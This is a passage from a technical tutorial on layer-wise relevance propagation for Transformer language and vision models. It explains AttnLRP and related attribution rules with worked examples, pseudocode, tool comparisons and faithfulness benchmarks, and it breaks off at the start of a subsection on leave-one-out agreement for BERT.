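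The earlier neuron has contributions of 8 and −3 and a relevance of 10. With γ = 0.25, the strengthened contribution is 10 and the denominator is 5 + 2 = 7, so the inputs receive 14.3 and −4.3 instead of the ε-rule's 16 and −6. The effect is much larger when contributions nearly cancel. For 3.01 and −3, the γ-rule gives 49 and −39 instead of 3,010 and −3,000. Both rules preserve the total of 10. However, the γ-rule makes opposing evidence look weaker than it was, which is a drawback for readers who want to know what counted against a class.

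The published settings use γ = 0.25 in the convolution that turns pixels into patch vectors and γ = 0.05 in most linear layers. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the one that follows attention, keep the ε-rule. These settings came from a search over several rules and also worked best on two larger vision Transformers, though other models may need different values. A version for the softmax keeps only the positive terms of its expansion but takes more computation.

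On standard vision Transformers, the γ-rule improves scores far more than propagating relevance through the softmax does. In a perturbation test on ViT-Base, it raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the same γ-rule reached 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in these models when computing time matters. Because they tuned γ for faithfulness in perturbation tests, the untuned methods in the comparison were at a disadvantage.

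### Different scores for the same function

Halving the relevance at every product makes the scores depend on the order in which a network multiplies. You et al. show this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the relevance of 24 splits into 12 for the intermediate result and 12 for the 4. The intermediate result's 12 then splits equally between the 2 and the 3, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network first multiplies 3 by 4, the scores are (12, 6, 6). The two networks have the same output and the same gradients for every input, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance. Setting any one of the numbers to zero removes the whole 24, so leave-one-out gives all three the same score.

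Sundararajan et al. had already found such a violation in older LRP rules, using two arrangements of ReLUs. You et al. looked for it in a working attention model. They removed the softmax, which leaves linear attention, a product of three matrices that can be computed as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). In the first order, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. In the second, it gives half to the queries and a quarter each to the keys and values.

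They trained a one-layer model of this kind to 85 per cent accuracy on small images of handwritten digits, then computed it in both orders with the same weights. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. Neither method agreed well with leave-one-out on this model. The correlations were about 0.07 and −0.07 for the two orders of AttnLRP, and −0.37 for integrated gradients. Implementation invariance therefore doesn't make an attribution faithful.

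An ordinary Transformer can't switch between these two orders because the softmax comes between the products, so AttnLRP won't produce two different heatmaps for Llama in this way. But the experiment shows that the shares for queries, keys and values partly depend on the order in which the computation performs its products. That is a problem for a heatmap meant to show which words the prediction depends on. It matters less to someone studying the network's internal steps, since those steps differ between the two versions.

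You et al. also identify two possible errors in the softmax rule. First, a softmax gives equal weights to tokens with equal logits, and LRP may spread relevance over these tokens even though none of them supplied evidence. This objection applies more to the older rules than to AttnLRP, which gives no relevance to a logit of zero. Second, the straight-line approximation describes small changes, but removing a token is a large change. The two-token example supports this second objection, since AttnLRP gives token 1 a score near zero even though removing it raises the output by 3. On BERT, they found that CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out clearly better than AttnLRP does on short film reviews, but barely better on long ones.

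As a remedy, You et al. suggest treating a larger part of the attention block as a single unit with one rule. Researchers do something similar in image networks, where they merge batch normalisation, another kind of rescaling layer, with the convolution before it to remove a similar dependence on the arrangement. For example, applying AttnLRP's rule for N factors to the whole three-number product at once gives each number 8 in either order, the same as integrated gradients. However, a block that includes a softmax isn't a plain product and would need a new rule, which they neither derived nor tested.

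### Relevance for positions

A Transformer also uses the order of its tokens. In *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that no earlier LRP method assigns relevance to this information. Their method, PA-LRP, keeps the AttnLRP rules and adds separate scores for positions.

In models such as BERT, PA-LRP uses the ε-rule to divide the relevance of the first block's input between the token embedding and the position embedding, one coordinate at a time. If the token embedding contributes 3, the position embedding contributes 1 and their sum has a relevance of 8, the token gets 6 and the position gets 2. In three sizes of DeiT, a vision Transformer, the position embeddings received 16.75 per cent of the total relevance in the smallest model, 22.39 per cent in the middle one and 9.22 per cent in the largest. A heatmap that scores only the token or patch embeddings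 omits this share, while one that scores the sum includes it without showing it separately.

Llama's rotary encodings leave no position embedding to score. The angles of the matrices that rotate the queries and keys grow with the token's position, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between them. AttnLRP treats the rotation as a constant and passes all the relevance to the unrotated query or key. PA-LRP treats it as one of the factors in a product, so the rotation matrix Mᵢ at position i receives half:

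R(Mᵢ) = ½ R(rotated query i) + ½ R(rotated key i).

PA-LRP collects these amounts in every layer, adds them to the token's ordinary relevance and keeps only the positive entries.

Bakish and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned on film reviews, by restoring tokens from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve of the model's output was 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.796 for PA-LRP, and the squared error was 7.63 for AttnLRP and 6.52 for PA-LRP. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the area on multiple-choice questions was 0.365 for AttnLRP and 0.377 for PA-LRP. For next-word prediction, the two areas were nearly the same, at 0.559 and 0.562. On DeiT, PA-LRP did better in all six comparisons with the lowest-scoring patches masked first, but worse in three of the six with the highest-scoring patches masked first.

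The positional scores alone did nearly as well, with an area of 0.771 on the film reviews, and Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries an important signal. For rotary encodings, the formula suggests another explanation, because it always assigns the rotation half of the relevance of the query and key, whether the model attended to a token because of its position or its meaning. A heatmap of "positional" relevance in Llama therefore mostly shows query and key relevance, collected at each layer before it propagates further down.

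At least part of PA-LRP's improvement over AttnLRP comes from how it adds up relevance. When it did not collect positive relevance separately in each layer, its area on the film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Discarding the negative entries also means that the final scores no longer preserve the total relevance, although the propagation rules were designed to preserve it.

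The theoretical case for positional relevance is weaker than the experimental one. Bakish and colleagues describe a small model with ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts each attention logit by the distance between two tokens. The model ignores what its tokens are, and its value vectors are all the same constant. Existing LRP rules give every token a score of zero, which Bakish and colleagues call unfaithful. But zero is the correct score for how much each word mattered, since changing the words wouldn't change the output. The proof also leaves out the softmax. With a softmax, the positions wouldn't matter either, because the attention weights would add up to 1 and the output would be the same constant at any distance.

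Their rule for ALiBi also has a practical problem. It takes the relevance assigned to the distance between two tokens and divides it between their position numbers in proportion to each number's contribution. For neighbouring tokens at positions 100 and 99, the distance is 1, and the ε-rule turns a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. These opposing scores are larger for neighbouring tokens further into the text.

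## Running an attribution on a language model, step by step

Suppose a Llama model continues "The pictures of Martha" with "do", and someone wants to know which words led to the plural form. Before computing anything, they have to decide which number to explain and how to reduce thousands of scores to one per word. CP-LRP and AttnLRP also require changes to the model's code, which can go wrong without any error message.

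### Choosing the target

The difference between the logits for "do" and "does" at the last position, before the softmax, is a better target than the logit for "do" alone. The "do" logit also rises with evidence unrelated to whether the subject is singular or plural. For example, a verb is likely after "The pictures of Martha", and that raises both logits. Arras and colleagues call explaining the difference a contrastive explanation, following a 2022 paper by Yin and Neubig.

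Each logit is the dot product of the final vector h with that word's column in the output matrix, so the difference between the two logits is h · (U_do − U_does). Anything in h that adds the same amount to both logits cancels. The numbers below are invented, but they add up as CP-LRP scores would in a model without biases.

| Token | "do" | "does" | "do" minus "does" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
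| The | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| pictures | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| of | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Martha | 2.0 | 2.7 | −0.7 |
| Total | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.5 |

"Martha" counts in favour of "do" in the first column because it helps to predict a verb of either form. In the last column it counts against "do", as expected of a singular noun. The start token, which many models put before every text, has the highest score in the first column and a score near zero in the last.

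The heatmap for a difference between two outputs equals the difference between their heatmaps with Gradient×Input, CP-LRP, AttnLRP, and integrated gradients from a fixed baseline. This isn't true of GAE, which clips negative numbers, or of gradient lengths, so those methods need a run on the difference itself.

The competing word determines what the heatmap explains. Comparing "do" with "does" shows which input words influenced the verb's grammatical number, while comparing "do" with "hang" shows which influenced the choice of verb. Both words should be single tokens, and Arras and colleagues dropped every sentence in which either verb form was split into several tokens.

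With GPT-2, a difference between logits is also needed because the logits are mostly negative. This is harmless in training, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. But if "do" has a logit of −30 and "does" has −33, the CP-LRP scores for "do" must add up to −30, so the input words seem to count against "do" even though it has the higher logit. LXT's *Quickstart*, the guide to a software library for relevance propagation, warns that heatmaps for GPT-2 can come out with their signs reversed, especially on short prompts. It recommends subtracting the average of all the other logits, which also works when there is no obvious competitor. This is only loosely equivalent to explaining the softmax output, though the guide calls the two equivalent, because the softmax weights each competing word by its probability, whereas the average counts all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000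 tokens equally. The guide also says this remedy has no official benchmarks yet.

### Answers and reasoning chains of many tokens

For a longer answer, one forward pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives every logit needed, because the logit for each answer token is at the position before it. When Mixtral answered in full sentences, Achtibat and colleagues located the tokens that made up the correct answer, computed a heatmap for each and added the heatmaps together. This is equivalent to explaining the sum of the logits, so it takes only one backward pass. For Flan-T5, which usually gives the answer directly, they explained only the answer's first token.

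Summing the scores over answer tokens can give a prompt word a total near zero if it supports one token and opposes another. Later answer tokens also depend on earlier ones, so some of the score is assigned to the answer instead of the prompt. Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan, 2026) avoids cancellation between tokens by keeping a separate heatmap for each generated token, but the reader then has to examine all of them.

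Reasoning chains make the second problem worse. Suppose the model first writes "The subject is pictures, which is plural" and then answers "do". A heatmap for "do" may put nearly all the score on "plural". This could be right for the last step, but "pictures" in the prompt would look unimportant because each generated token enters the next step as a fixed input, and no gradient passes through the choice of token.

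One way around this is to explain next why the model produced "plural" rather than "singular", then work backward through the generated tokens until the scores reach the prompt. Following only the highest-scoring tokens keeps the work manageable but can miss an influence spread over many tokens. Multiplying every token's shares together would automate the tracing, but this is attention rollout applied to generated text, and it would need unsigned scores.

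### From coordinates to words

Gradient×Input and relevance propagation give a score to each coordinate of a token's embedding, which has 2,048 coordinates in Llama 3.2 1B. Adding up these scores gives each token a single signed score and preserves the total across tokens.

The alternatives to summing are the L1 norm, which adds absolute values, and the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length. If a token has two coordinates with scores of 3 and −2, the sum is 1, the L1 norm is 5 and the L2 norm is about 3.6. Both norms lose the sign. They can also rank a token highest when its scores cancel and it has no net effect.

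Norms are more reasonable for a plain gradient, which measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Arras and colleagues tried the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm because, unlike the ordinary L2 norm, both add up across tokens. If a word is split into two tokens whose gradients have L2 norms of 3 and 4, their combined gradient has a norm of 5, not 7, but the squared norms, 9 and 16, add up to the combined squared norm of 25.

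Words often consist of several tokens. In the grammar test, about 11 per cent of verb subjects took more than one token in Llama 3, and about 15 per cent in GPT-2. For signed scores, the natural choice is to add the token scores before taking any absolute value, so that tokens scoring 2 and −1.5 give the word 0.5 and not 3.5. The word scores then have the same total as the token scores. But a rare name split into five tokens can outrank a short word even if none of the name's tokens scored highly. Averaging the token scores avoids this, but the total of the word scores then no longer corresponds to the target's value.

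### Changing the model's code

AttnLRP can run as Gradient×Input on an altered model, as CP-LRP does. Below, half(p) keeps the value of p, as detach(p) does, but lets half the gradient through.

```
half(p) = 0.5 * p + detach(0.5 * p)

# both methods
RMSNorm:      y = weight * x / detach(sqrt(mean(x^2) + eps))
activation g: y = x * detach(g(x) / x)       # y = 0 where x = 0

# CP-LRP
attention:    O = detach(softmax(Q K^T / sqrt(d))) V
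gated layer:  h = detach(g(W1 x)) * (W2 x)

# AttnLRP
attention:    O = half(softmax(half(Q K^T / sqrt(d))) V)
gated layer:  h = half(g(W1 x) * (W2 x))     # g altered as above
```

The AttnLRP version comes from Arras and colleagues. For a product ab whose output has gradient G, the altered code gives each factor a gradient times input of abG/2, half the product's relevance. The softmax needs no change, because the AttnLRP rule for it is already Gradient×Input. Setting the activation's output to zero where x = 0 loses no relevance, because GELU and SiLU are zero there and their relevance is zero too.

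The attribution itself is short:

```
E      = embeddings of the prompt tokens, with gradients tracked
logits = model(E) at the last position
target = logits["do"] - logits["does"]
run the backward pass from target
score of token i = sum over k of E[i,k] * gradient[i,k]
```

The program has to start from the embeddings because it can't differentiate with respect to integer token IDs. Turning off gradients for the model's parameters saves memory.

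The two-token example is a good test of the altered attention code, with the attention logits and values as inputs and the output of 2 as the target. The scores should add up to 2 for CP-LRP and to 0.588 for AttnLRP. A total of 1.176 means the changes did not take effect and the program is still computing ordinary Gradient×Input.

### Shared heads, fused kernels and low precision

Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. This needs no extra rule when the attribution uses gradients, because the software sums the gradients from all the query heads that share a vector. But ALTI-Logit uses a separate forward pass, which has to handle the shared heads explicitly.

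Mistakes are common in implementing RMSNorm. The sample code in LXT's documentation subtracts the mean, which is a step from layer normalisation. Copying that line into a Llama model would change the model's output. Some models also normalise their queries and keys, and AttnLRP needs the same detached divisor there. Without it, nearly all the relevance on that path disappears.

Fused kernels are a greater obstacle. These optimised routines compute the attention output in blocks and normally don't return the attention weights, so there are no weights to detach. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes the options in Transformers, a library many people use to load open models. The options include several fused kernels and an "eager" version, which uses plain matrix multiplication.

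CP-LRP can still use a fused kernel if the program detaches the queries and keys before passing them in, because the attention weights depend on nothing else. For AttnLRP, LXT halves the gradient at the queries, the keys and the kernel's output. The values then get half the relevance, and the queries and keys get a quarter each before the softmax rule applies, as in the pseudocode. GAE needs the attention weights, so it requires the eager version. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, users can also register their own attention function, which is a convenient place for these changes.

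Many people load large models with their weights compressed to 4 bits. Achtibat and colleagues did this with Mixtral and ran the computation in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. They left open how such formats affect the scores. Arras and colleagues report that the number format used for the computation made almost no difference to their results, but their comparison did not cover 4-bit weights. A heatmap from a compressed model explains that model's predictions, which may differ from the original's.

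The number format matters more when the difference between logits is small. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a difference of 0.1 between two logits near 14 is hardly more than rounding error. LXT's guide converts the products of embedding and gradient to 32-bit numbers before adding them up.

### Three tools

LXT ("LRP eXplains Transformers") is the library that accompanies the AttnLRP paper. LRPx is a compact toolbox by Arras and colleagues. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which is designed to work on any architecture without changes to the model.

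| | LXT 2.1 | LRPx | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Altered layers, then Gradient×Input | Altered layers, then Gradient×Input | A rule for each basic tensor operation |
| Models | Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2, vision Transformers | BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 in the paper | 15 architectures, including speech and state-space models |
| For a new architecture | Write new patches | Alter its nonlinear layers | Add a rule only if an operation lacks one |

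Arras and colleagues compared the speed of LRPx with that of the February 2025 version of LXT, which computed relevance explicitly at each layer. Across 1,000 sentences and two types of graphics card, LRPx was 1.8 to 2 times faster on BERT-base and 1.5 to 1.6 times faster on the smaller Llama 3.2 model. That comparison is out of date because LXT's developers no longer maintain that slower variant. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the page for LXT release 2.1, recommends the Gradient×Input form and credits it to Arras and colleagues.

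DynamicLRP works on the graph of operations that PyTorch, which all three tools are built on, records for computing gradients. PyTorch stores only the values those gradients need. The gradient of a sum with respect to each input is 1, so the graph doesn't keep the two numbers added, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches stored values. It recomputes the missing numbers from these, then passes on the relevance it had held back.

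DynamicLRP's rules for 47 types of operation covered 99.92 per cent of the 31,465 operations in the 15 architectures. Coverage shows that a rule exists for an operation, not that the rule is good. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each input. If the residual path carries 10 and attention adds −2, a relevance of 8 then splits into 6.67 and 1.33, so attention appears to have supported an output that it lowered. The ε-rule gives 10 and −2. Scores computed with the absolute-size rule shouldn't be compared with CP-LRP or AttnLRP scores. Lee and Millan Arias describe DynamicLRP as practical for models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which is small for a current language model.

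They also describe LXT as needing a custom copy of every model. LXT's own documentation describes patching Hugging Face's existing code as an alternative, which is less work, though someone still has to write the patches. LXT is the easiest choice for a supported Llama or Gemma model, and DynamicLRP is more attractive for an unusual architecture. LXT's pages also state that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, so companies should check the terms first.

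### Checking the result

The code changes should not affect the model's predictions, so the first check is to compare the logits before and after, using the same kernel and number format. A gap of 0.06 in bfloat16 is rounding error, but one as large as 2 is a bug. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can also cause a mismatch. Hugging Face's models must be in training mode to use gradient checkpointing, which saves memory, so LXT sets dropout to zero.

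The second check is to set all biases to zero and sum CP-LRP's relevance scores, which should equal the target. Zeroing the biases changes the prediction, so this tests only the code, not the original heatmap. Llama's layers have no biases, so the check works on the real model and prompt. In the invented table, the last column must sum to 2.5. With GPT-2 and BERT, the sum must also include the position embeddings, or it won't equal the target even if the code is correct.

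AttnLRP fails this check by design, because every attention softmax absorbs part of the relevance. Each part of the network can still be checked separately, since activation times gradient gives the relevance at any point. At each product of attention weights and values, the relevance of the weights plus that of the values should equal the relevance of the output. In the two-token example, this is 1 + 1 = 2. Normalisation and gated layers should also preserve the total, apart from biases. If relevance disappears anywhere other than a softmax or a bias, a rule is missing.

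### Large scores on the first token

The first token often dominates the finished heatmap, as it did with CP-LRP on the Everest question. Arras and colleagues saw ALTI-Logit give high scores to both the start token and the verb's subject in example sentences on Llama 3.2. AttnLRP can also have this problem, and LXT's list of supported models includes the note "Attribution skewed toward first token" for Qwen 3.

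The likely cause is how the models themselves distribute attention. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head must put that weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. In a decoder, it often goes to the first token, which every position can see. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and BERT's separator token seems to play the same role.

The mask in a decoder then turns the attention sink into a relevance sink. The first position can attend only to itself, so any relevance that reaches it, in any layer, ends up on the first token. For the same reason, its vectors are identical for every prompt that begins with that token. Its contribution to the prediction is rather like a bias whose strength each head adjusts. A high score on the first token can therefore reflect the computation accurately without providing any information about "pictures" or "Martha".

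Attributing the difference between two logits helps, because it removes whatever the first token adds to both answers. If the first token still has a large score, it's best to print that score beside the heatmap and set the colour scale from the other tokens. LXT's sample code divides all scores by the largest absolute value, so if the start token scored 60, "pictures", with a score of 4, would get only 7 per cent of the full colour. Rescaling the other scores to make up for the first token's share would credit the words with relevance they didn't contribute.

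Deleting the start token from the prompt is worse, because the model may behave differently without it and "The" could become the new sink. Models without a start token always have this problem, because the first real word's score mixes its meaning with its role as a sink. Moving the word to a later position and repeating the attribution gives some indication of which accounts for the score.

After the first token, the main thing to read is the sign of each score, which shows whether the token counted for or against the target. In an example from LXT's guide, a BERT model labels a sentence containing "they has lots of parameters" as grammatically acceptable. The word "has" gets a negative score, so it counted against that label even though the model chose it.

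### Time and memory

| Method | Passes through the model | What it has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, rollout | 1 forward | All attention matrices |
| GAE | 1 forward, 1 backward | All attention matrices and their gradients |
| ALTI-Logit | 2 forward | Attention matrices, each layer's inputs and outputs |
| DecompX | 1 extended forward | A vector for every pair of tokens |
| Gradient×Input, CP-LRP, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Each layer's activations |
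| Integrated gradients, m steps | m forward, m backward | Each layer's activations, one step at a time |
| Leave-one-out | 1 forward per token, plus 1 | No more than ordinary use |

As prompts get longer, attention matrices soon take up the most memory. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters has 16 layers of 32 heads, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens produces 512 matrices with 16 million entries each, or about 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Leave-one-out would need 4,001 forward passes for the same prompt.

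CP-LRP and AttnLRP avoid both overheads if they use a fused kernel. Gradient checkpointing reduces their memory use further by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. According to Achtibat and colleagues, this requires two forward passes and one backward pass, and memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers.

Each additional target needs its own backward pass but can reuse the same forward pass. Computing a separate heatmap for each token of a 500-token answer therefore takes 500 backward passes, while computing only the sum of those heatmaps takes one.

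## Testing a heatmap and choosing between methods

The checks in the previous section show whether a program computes CP-LRP or AttnLRP correctly, but not whether the scores reflect what the model used. In ordinary use nobody knows the correct attribution, so a test of faithfulness has to use a measurable substitute, such as the effect of removing tokens or the position of a word that the model presumably needed. Each substitute involves an assumption, and the ranking of methods can change from one test to another.

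### Perturbation curves

The perturbation tests in earlier sections remove tokens in order of their scores and record the target after each step, either from the highest score down ("most relevant first") or from the lowest up ("least relevant first"). The average gap between the two curves, which should be large for a faithful heatmap, gives a single number:

Δ = (1/N) Σₖ [f(k lowest removed) − f(k highest removed)], for k = 1, …, N,

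where N is the number of tokens. A random order scores about zero. A negative score means that the tokens at the bottom of the ranking support the target more than those at the top.

In the two-token example, CP-LRP ranks token 2 first. Deleting token 2 lowers the output from 2 to 1, and deleting token 1 raises it to 5. The gap between the two outputs is 4 after one deletion and 0 after both, so Δ is 2. The attention weights rank token 1 first, which gives a Δ of −2. AttnLRP and integrated gradients, from either baseline, also rank token 2 first and get a Δ of 2, although the values they assign to token 1 range from 0.16 to −1.74. The test depends only on how a method ranks the tokens, so it can't confirm the sign of a token's value or a claim that one word mattered twice as much as another.

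Some studies instead start from an empty input and restore tokens. Achtibat and colleagues point out that this gives the same areas, because restoring the lowest-scoring tokens first goes through the same inputs, in reverse order, as removing the highest-scoring tokens first. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two measures in the ALTI experiments, sample similar curves at a few cut-offs. Good results on all of these measures therefore provide much less evidence than good results on four independent tests would.

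### What counts as removing a token

The result of leave-one-out, which looks like the most direct test, depends on how the experimenter removes the token. The table gives the leave-one-out scores for four ways of removing a token in the two-token example. The last column shows which of Gradient×Input, CP-LRP, AttnLRP and integrated gradients (from the two baselines used earlier) comes closest to those scores.

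| Form of removal | Token 1 | Token 2 | Closest attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the token out of attention | −3 | 1 | Integrated gradients, average baseline |
| Replace its logit with 0 and its value with 3, the average | −2 | 0.5 | Integrated gradients, average baseline |
| Set its logit and value to zero | −0.5 | 1.25 | Gradient×Input |
| Set only its value to zero | 0.75 | 1.25 | CP-LRP |

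Token 1 appears to have lowered the output when it is masked, but to have raised it when only its value is set to zero, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. CP-LRP also holds the attention weights constant, so it matches the second test exactly, and choosing that test decides in advance that CP-LRP will win.

Real tests remove tokens in different ways. You et al. remove a token from BERT through the attention mask, as in the first row. Jantsch et al. replace token embeddings in language models with zero vectors, which is closer to the third row. In a Llama model, RMSNorm maps a zero vector to zero, so the token's key and value in the first layer are zero. A zero key produces an attention logit of zero, but the softmax still gives the token a share of the attention. The token's position also collects information from earlier tokens and passes it on in later layers.

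### Inputs unlike the training data

Removal also creates texts unlike those the model saw in training. If a test replaces half of a review with zeros, the prediction may collapse because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing words contained little evidence. This problem affects leave-one-out and gets worse along a perturbation curve as more words are removed.

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this problem and, following Blücher and colleagues (2024), measure the area between the two curves. Both orders remove the same number of tokens at each step, so any damage that depends only on that number cancels out. This only partly solves the problem, because the damage can also depend on which tokens are removed. For example, removing the function words from a review makes it strange in a different way than removing the adjectives does.

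Jantsch and colleagues limit the damage by removing tokens only from the review or the supporting paragraph. They leave the instructions and the question intact, so the test doesn't break the sentence just before the predicted word.

Activation patching avoids blanks. It replaces an internal value with the value the model computes on another real input, such as "The picture of Martha" in place of "The pictures of Martha". Each value comes from real text, though the combination may still be new to the model. Jantsch and colleagues used patching to check their scores for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 sentences from the recipient task. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the patching effects, and 14 heads were in the top 20 by both measures. This agreement supports their ranking of the important heads, but it doesn't test a heatmap over words. Patching also needs a suitable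 second input and a separate forward pass for each component.

Another reply is to retrain, as Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018. The experimenter removes the highest-scoring parts from the training examples too, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. The new model has been trained on examples with gaps, but it isn't the model the heatmap explains. Suppose a review contains "brilliant" and "superb", and the original classifier relied only on "brilliant". With "brilliant" removed, a new classifier could learn to use "superb" and stay accurate, which would make a correct heatmap look wrong.

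### Marked evidence, planted shortcuts and random weights

Experimenters can also test a heatmap without removing any of the input. They mark the words that should decide the prediction, such as a verb's subject or the answer to a question, and check whether the heatmap highlights them. This assumes that the model used those words. Researchers usually keep only correct predictions to make this more likely, but a model can predict correctly without using the marked words. Achtibat and colleagues concede that the assumption isn't entirely accurate in their question-answering test and treat the results as a trend.

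How the methods compare also depends on the measure. In that test, GAE and AttnLRP both placed the top-scoring token inside the answer 94 per cent of the time on Flan-T5-XL. Achtibat and colleagues also compared all positively scored tokens with the marked answer. The overlap (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set) was 0.84 for AttnLRP but 0.53 for GAE, which also gave positive scores to much of the surrounding text.

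Arras and colleagues tried a stricter measure on subject-verb agreement. It counts the subject as correct if its relevance score is positive, and every other token as correct if its score is zero or below. Random scores get 0.50 on this measure. AttnLRP got 0.33 to 0.41, while Gradient×Input, which did poorly on their other measures, got 0.50 to 0.61. They concluded that the measure was flawed, because words other than the subject can also support the right verb form.

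A planted shortcut makes the assumption easier to check. The experimenter inserts an artificial token into the training texts so that it determines the label, trains a classifier, and confirms that the classifier follows the token even when the rest of the text conflicts with it. A faithful heatmap should then rank that token first. Bastings and colleagues proposed a protocol of this kind in 2022, and Arras and colleagues recommend synthetic tasks to complement their own benchmark. The remaining assumption is that a method that finds a single obvious clue also works on ordinary text, where the evidence may be spread over many words.

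Parameter randomisation, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and computes the heatmap again for the same input. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be a good account of what the model learned. In the two-token example, randomising everything above the attention layer leaves the attention weights at 0.75 and 0.25, so the attention map fails. CP-LRP's scores change because the relevance starts from a different output and passes through different weights. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since Gradient×Input also depends on all the weights but barely outperformed random scores on Llama 2.

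### Perturbation tests on Llama 2

Achtibat and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons in 2024. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two tasks, with 4,000 texts for each. For film reviews, they trained one extra layer on top of the frozen model, which then classified 93 per cent of reviews correctly. For Wikipedia articles, the model predicted the next word after 512 tokens. They used zero as the replacement value and measured the area between the two logit curves.

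| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | −0.82 | 2.01 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| GAE | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. AtMan suppresses one token at a time inside the attention layers and records the effect.

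AttnLRP led on both tasks. On Wikipedia, GAE came closer to it than CP-LRP did, which is a strong result for a method that clips opposing evidence and multiplies its maps across layers. GAE's distorted scores matter less in a perturbation test as long as they rank the tokens well. Rollout did much worse than random, probably because it drifts towards the earliest tokens in a decoder, while the next word usually depends more on recent text.

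Grad-CAM's performance depends heavily on the task. Its score on film reviews was below zero, but in question answering with Mixtral, the token it ranked highest was part of the answer 82 per cent of the time. An answer usually appears in one place, which the last layer's attention can point to, whereas a review's sentiment can come from words throughout the text.

Integrated gradients reached less than half of AttnLRP's score on both tasks. That score was measured with one configuration, and the method is sensitive to its baseline input and number of steps. Achtibat and colleagues report searching for good settings for AtMan, SmoothGrad and the rollout methods, so the methods compared with AttnLRP didn't all receive the same tuning.

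The averages are precise, but scores vary widely between texts. On Wikipedia, the standard error for AttnLRP was about 0.13, which with 4,000 texts implies a standard deviation of about 8. AttnLRP's average lead of 1.14 over GAE is therefore reliable, but it is little help in predicting which method will give the better heatmap for a particular paragraph.

In the ViT-Base test on 3,200 ImageNet pictures, the γ-rule raised CP-LRP's score to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on many partly covered versions of a picture, did worse at 4.71, and GAE scored 2.60.

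### Finding the subject of a verb

The 2025 benchmark by Arras and colleagues, introduced earlier for CP-LRP, also covers AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit. The table again gives the mean reciprocal rank of the verb's subject. It has no ALTI-Logit result for BERT.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.551 |
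| GPT-2 Small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2, and on BERT-base the length of the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP. When the methods are scored by the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject, the only change is that CP-LRP comes slightly ahead of ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, with 0.367 against 0.342 on the small model and 0.407 against 0.402 on the large one. Scores can be compared within a row but not between model families, because BERT's tokeniser splits the sentences into more tokens, which makes the subject harder to find by chance.

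Arras and colleagues don't know why the ranking of methods changes between model families whose components are mostly similar. One difference is Llama's gated feed-forward layers, which GPT-2 and BERT lack. That difference fits AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP on Llama and the improvement from the gating rule on Mixtral. It doesn't explain why AttnLRP falls behind CP-LRP on GPT-2, or why gradient length works well only on BERT.

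The benchmark also corrected an error in the earlier verb test by Ferrando and colleagues, which had marked the first subject in each sentence even when it belonged to another verb. With the old labels, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.81 on the new benchmark, so the verb-number results in the earlier ALTI-Logit table are probably too low. The new labels come from an automatic parser and contain some mistakes, but these should affect all methods about equally.

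### Agreement with leave-one-out on BERT

You et al. (2025) compared attributions with leave-one-out scores on BERT-base, using short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They correlated the two sets of token scores for each text, then averaged the correlations over texts. They also ran a perturbation test and reported the difference in results between the two removal orders.

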